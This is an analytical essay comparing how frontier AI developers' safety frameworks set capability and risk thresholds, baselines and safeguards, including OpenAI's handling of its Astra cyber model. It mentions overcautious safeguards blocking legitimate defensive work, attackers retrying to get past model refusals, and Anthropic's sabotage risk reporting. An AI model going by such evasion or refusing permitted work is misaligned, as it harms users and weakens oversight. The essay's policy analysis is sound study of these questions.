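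Google's thresholds are based on expected harm, which depends on every stage, including how many people attempt misuse and how much damage they do. No test measures expected harm, so Google has to choose scenarios and judge the later stages itself. Its thresholds therefore cover the most stages but also rely the most on judgement. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is very similar to the existing one.

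OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is unusual in referring directly to bottlenecks. Under this threshold, automating the technical work counts as a way to remove them, although making messages easier to write did not noticeably increase phishing in 2023. At the Critical level, the model needs no human help, so the attacker's skill hardly matters. The Critical threshold does not measure intent, access, defences or damage, but it avoids the difficulty of estimating how much a model helps a particular person.

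Anthropic restricts cyber use even without a cyber threshold. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November the company postponed a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what level of ability should lead to such a delay.

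The frameworks also differ in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. For known biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Because this is a claim about risk, it requires evidence about the model's capability, the safeguards, and the steps an attacker would still have to complete. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

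### Persuasion on one list and off the other

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biology and cyberattacks, but the 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a risk, which should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. Google added its threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's 2025 update.

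OpenAI and Google made opposite choices, but about somewhat different things. Persuasion can include changing minds with accurate arguments, whereas Google's threshold requires manipulative abilities and severe harm. OpenAI could therefore regard persuasion in general as a poor fit for its framework without contradicting Google's decision to track this narrower danger.

Persuasion easily meets the criterion of being measurable, since researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people. It meets the last criterion less clearly, because most of the effect of one conversation fades within months. But an election can't usually be held again once opinions have changed back, so whether persuasion meets this criterion depends on whether the harm is the changed opinion or the changed election result. Severity is also hard to judge, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or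 grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and neither measure suits a manipulated election.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives about eleven pages to assessing the manipulation threshold, more than it gives to the main thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks combined. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has separate parts for weapons and cyberattacks but none for manipulation. For manipulation, then, the report shows considerable work on the capability stage but less on the access stage.

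Both approaches have the same gap. The company that runs a chatbot is the organisation best placed to influence millions of people through it, and it also applies the framework.

### Which baseline counts as marginal

NIST's draft guidance on misuse uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including other AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use fixed baselines, from 2021 and 2023 respectively, and the choice of baseline can reverse a decision.

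Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice would have had a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task in 2021. Two companies then release equally capable models, either of which raises the chance to 10%. Each model adds nine percentage points compared with the 2021 baseline, but nothing compared with the tools now available, because those include the other model. Both companies can truthfully claim that their marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both models would cut the novice's chance from 10% to 1%.

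A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can also require safeguards that provide little protection. If anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, restricting another model mostly inconveniences honest users.

A baseline that changes as new tools become available, like NIST's, has to reflect what an attacker can use. A rival model that can do the task but reliably refuses gives an attacker little help, so counting its full ability as an existing tool would make the new model look safer than it is.

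Anthropic allows itself to make a marginal argument, which it defines as pointing to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies on this argument to continue, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These are useful checks on an argument that every developer has a reason to make, though Anthropic still decides when they apply.

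### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an account of the whole chain. Companies can use the Code to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, its safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI has therefore agreed to analyse manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

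Risk modelling under the Code means setting out the pathways by which a model could lead to harm. Developers write scenarios for each risk, then model them with methods that are at least state of the art. They must also estimate how likely and severe the harm is, using model tests and other evidence, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews.

A developer may express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. This flexibility makes sense for biology, where estimates of how many people would attempt an attack differ by orders of magnitude. But two developers could make very different assumptions about attackers and both write "moderate".

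Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers they define themselves. The Code requires them to define these tiers by capability and lets them add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. Developers must therefore analyse the later stages, but they can still set the limit of acceptable risk entirely by what a model can do.

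### Thresholds for ability or for harm

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the alternative, a risk threshold, which directly sets how much risk is too much. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

The case for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, and capability is only a rough guide to it. The same capability is less dangerous behind good safeguards, or when defenders use it too. A risk threshold can account for both, and it lets a company compare biological risks with cyber risks on one scale. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Aviation regulators, for instance, require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems be rarer than about one per billion flight hours.

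But aircraft engineers can test parts and count failures over millions of flights, while AI companies have few incidents from which to estimate the number of attackers or their success rate. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose low estimates, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong. Capability thresholds are easier to test and harder to dispute afterward.

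Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and then base most decisions on capability tests. Risk estimates could inform decisions more directly if they became more reliable. Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to explore setting the acceptable level themselves, because a private company has little legitimacy to decide how much danger the public should accept.

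Working backwards from acceptable damage to a capability threshold takes simple arithmetic, but it needs the same uncertain inputs. Suppose a company will accept an extra $100 million of expected damage a year from one kind of attack. If criminals make 200 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage, the model can raise their chance of success by at most five percentage points. If they make 2,000 attempts, it can raise it by at most half a point. A wrong estimate of the number of attempts therefore produces a wrong capability threshold, and the error is much harder to see in the threshold than in the estimate.

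This is still better than choosing a capability threshold with no stated level of risk behind it. A critic could at least dispute the figure of 200 attempts, and the company could revise the threshold when better records appeared.

### Raising safeguards for Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a capability threshold works under time pressure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that OpenAI had concluded the night before, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical ability. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

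By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and made working exploits. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and released it two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026).

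The evidence OpenAI gave in its August announcements and on 1 September covers the stages unevenly.

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks and expert tests |
| Access despite safeguards | Refusal tests and red-teaming |
| An actor with intent | No estimate of how many people would try |
| Useful help | No comparison of people with and without Astra |
| Remaining steps | Working exploits, but no real attack |
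| Evasion of defences | No estimate against an active security team |
| Damage | No estimate |

The capability evidence is strong but somewhat narrower than the Critical threshold, which requires new exploits in "many" hardened systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. The result plausibly extends to other systems, but that is a judgement. AISI's later Zero Energy results support OpenAI's conclusion, while Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets is harder to reconcile with it.

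On access, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so this isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed. It shows why a refusal rate alone is weak evidence that determined people can't get help.

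OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but most of the published numbers measure capability and refusals. The missing stages rest on the assumption that someone would use this capability to cause serious damage if they could get it. That assumption is fairly safe for cyberattacks, since criminals were already using weaker models to attack real organisations. It would be less safe for biology, where it isn't clear that many people want to cause an epidemic.

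A risk threshold could hardly have guided the first decision, because SaferAI needed eight weeks to estimate the risk from one ransomware scenario with human experts. OpenAI took about half that time to go from its first warning to a release.

### Acting before anyone is harmed

The main argument for acting early is that evidence of harm arrives too late, because losses take time to show up in records and safeguards take time to build.

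Stronger safeguards can be worth adding before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they cost $50 million in delays and lost use. If the model has the dangerous ability, releasing it without them would add $2 billion in expected damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of that. They are then worth adding if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has the ability.

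This calculation still depends on an estimate of harm. If the expected damage were $100 million instead, the safeguards would cost as much as they could save, even if the model certainly had the ability. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a capability has therefore made a rough judgement about the later stages, even if it doesn't write it down.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Not all of the delay and added expense came from preventing misuse, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face intrusion.

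OpenAI warned that its checks might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. If a safeguard stops defenders from finding a flaw and an attacker finds it with another tool, the safeguard has contributed to the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

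Companies try to reduce this problem by giving vetted users more access. Anthropic offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google has one called Fairwind. Vetting gives companies information that the request lacks, but it probably favours established organisations over the volunteers who maintain a lot of widely used software. It also fails if a verified customer resells access, as some resellers of Claude did with ordinary accounts.

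Precaution becomes less useful as a rule when models are so capable that nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) faced this problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A similar rule for misuse would make companies explain the later stages even when their capability tests no longer gave a clear answer.
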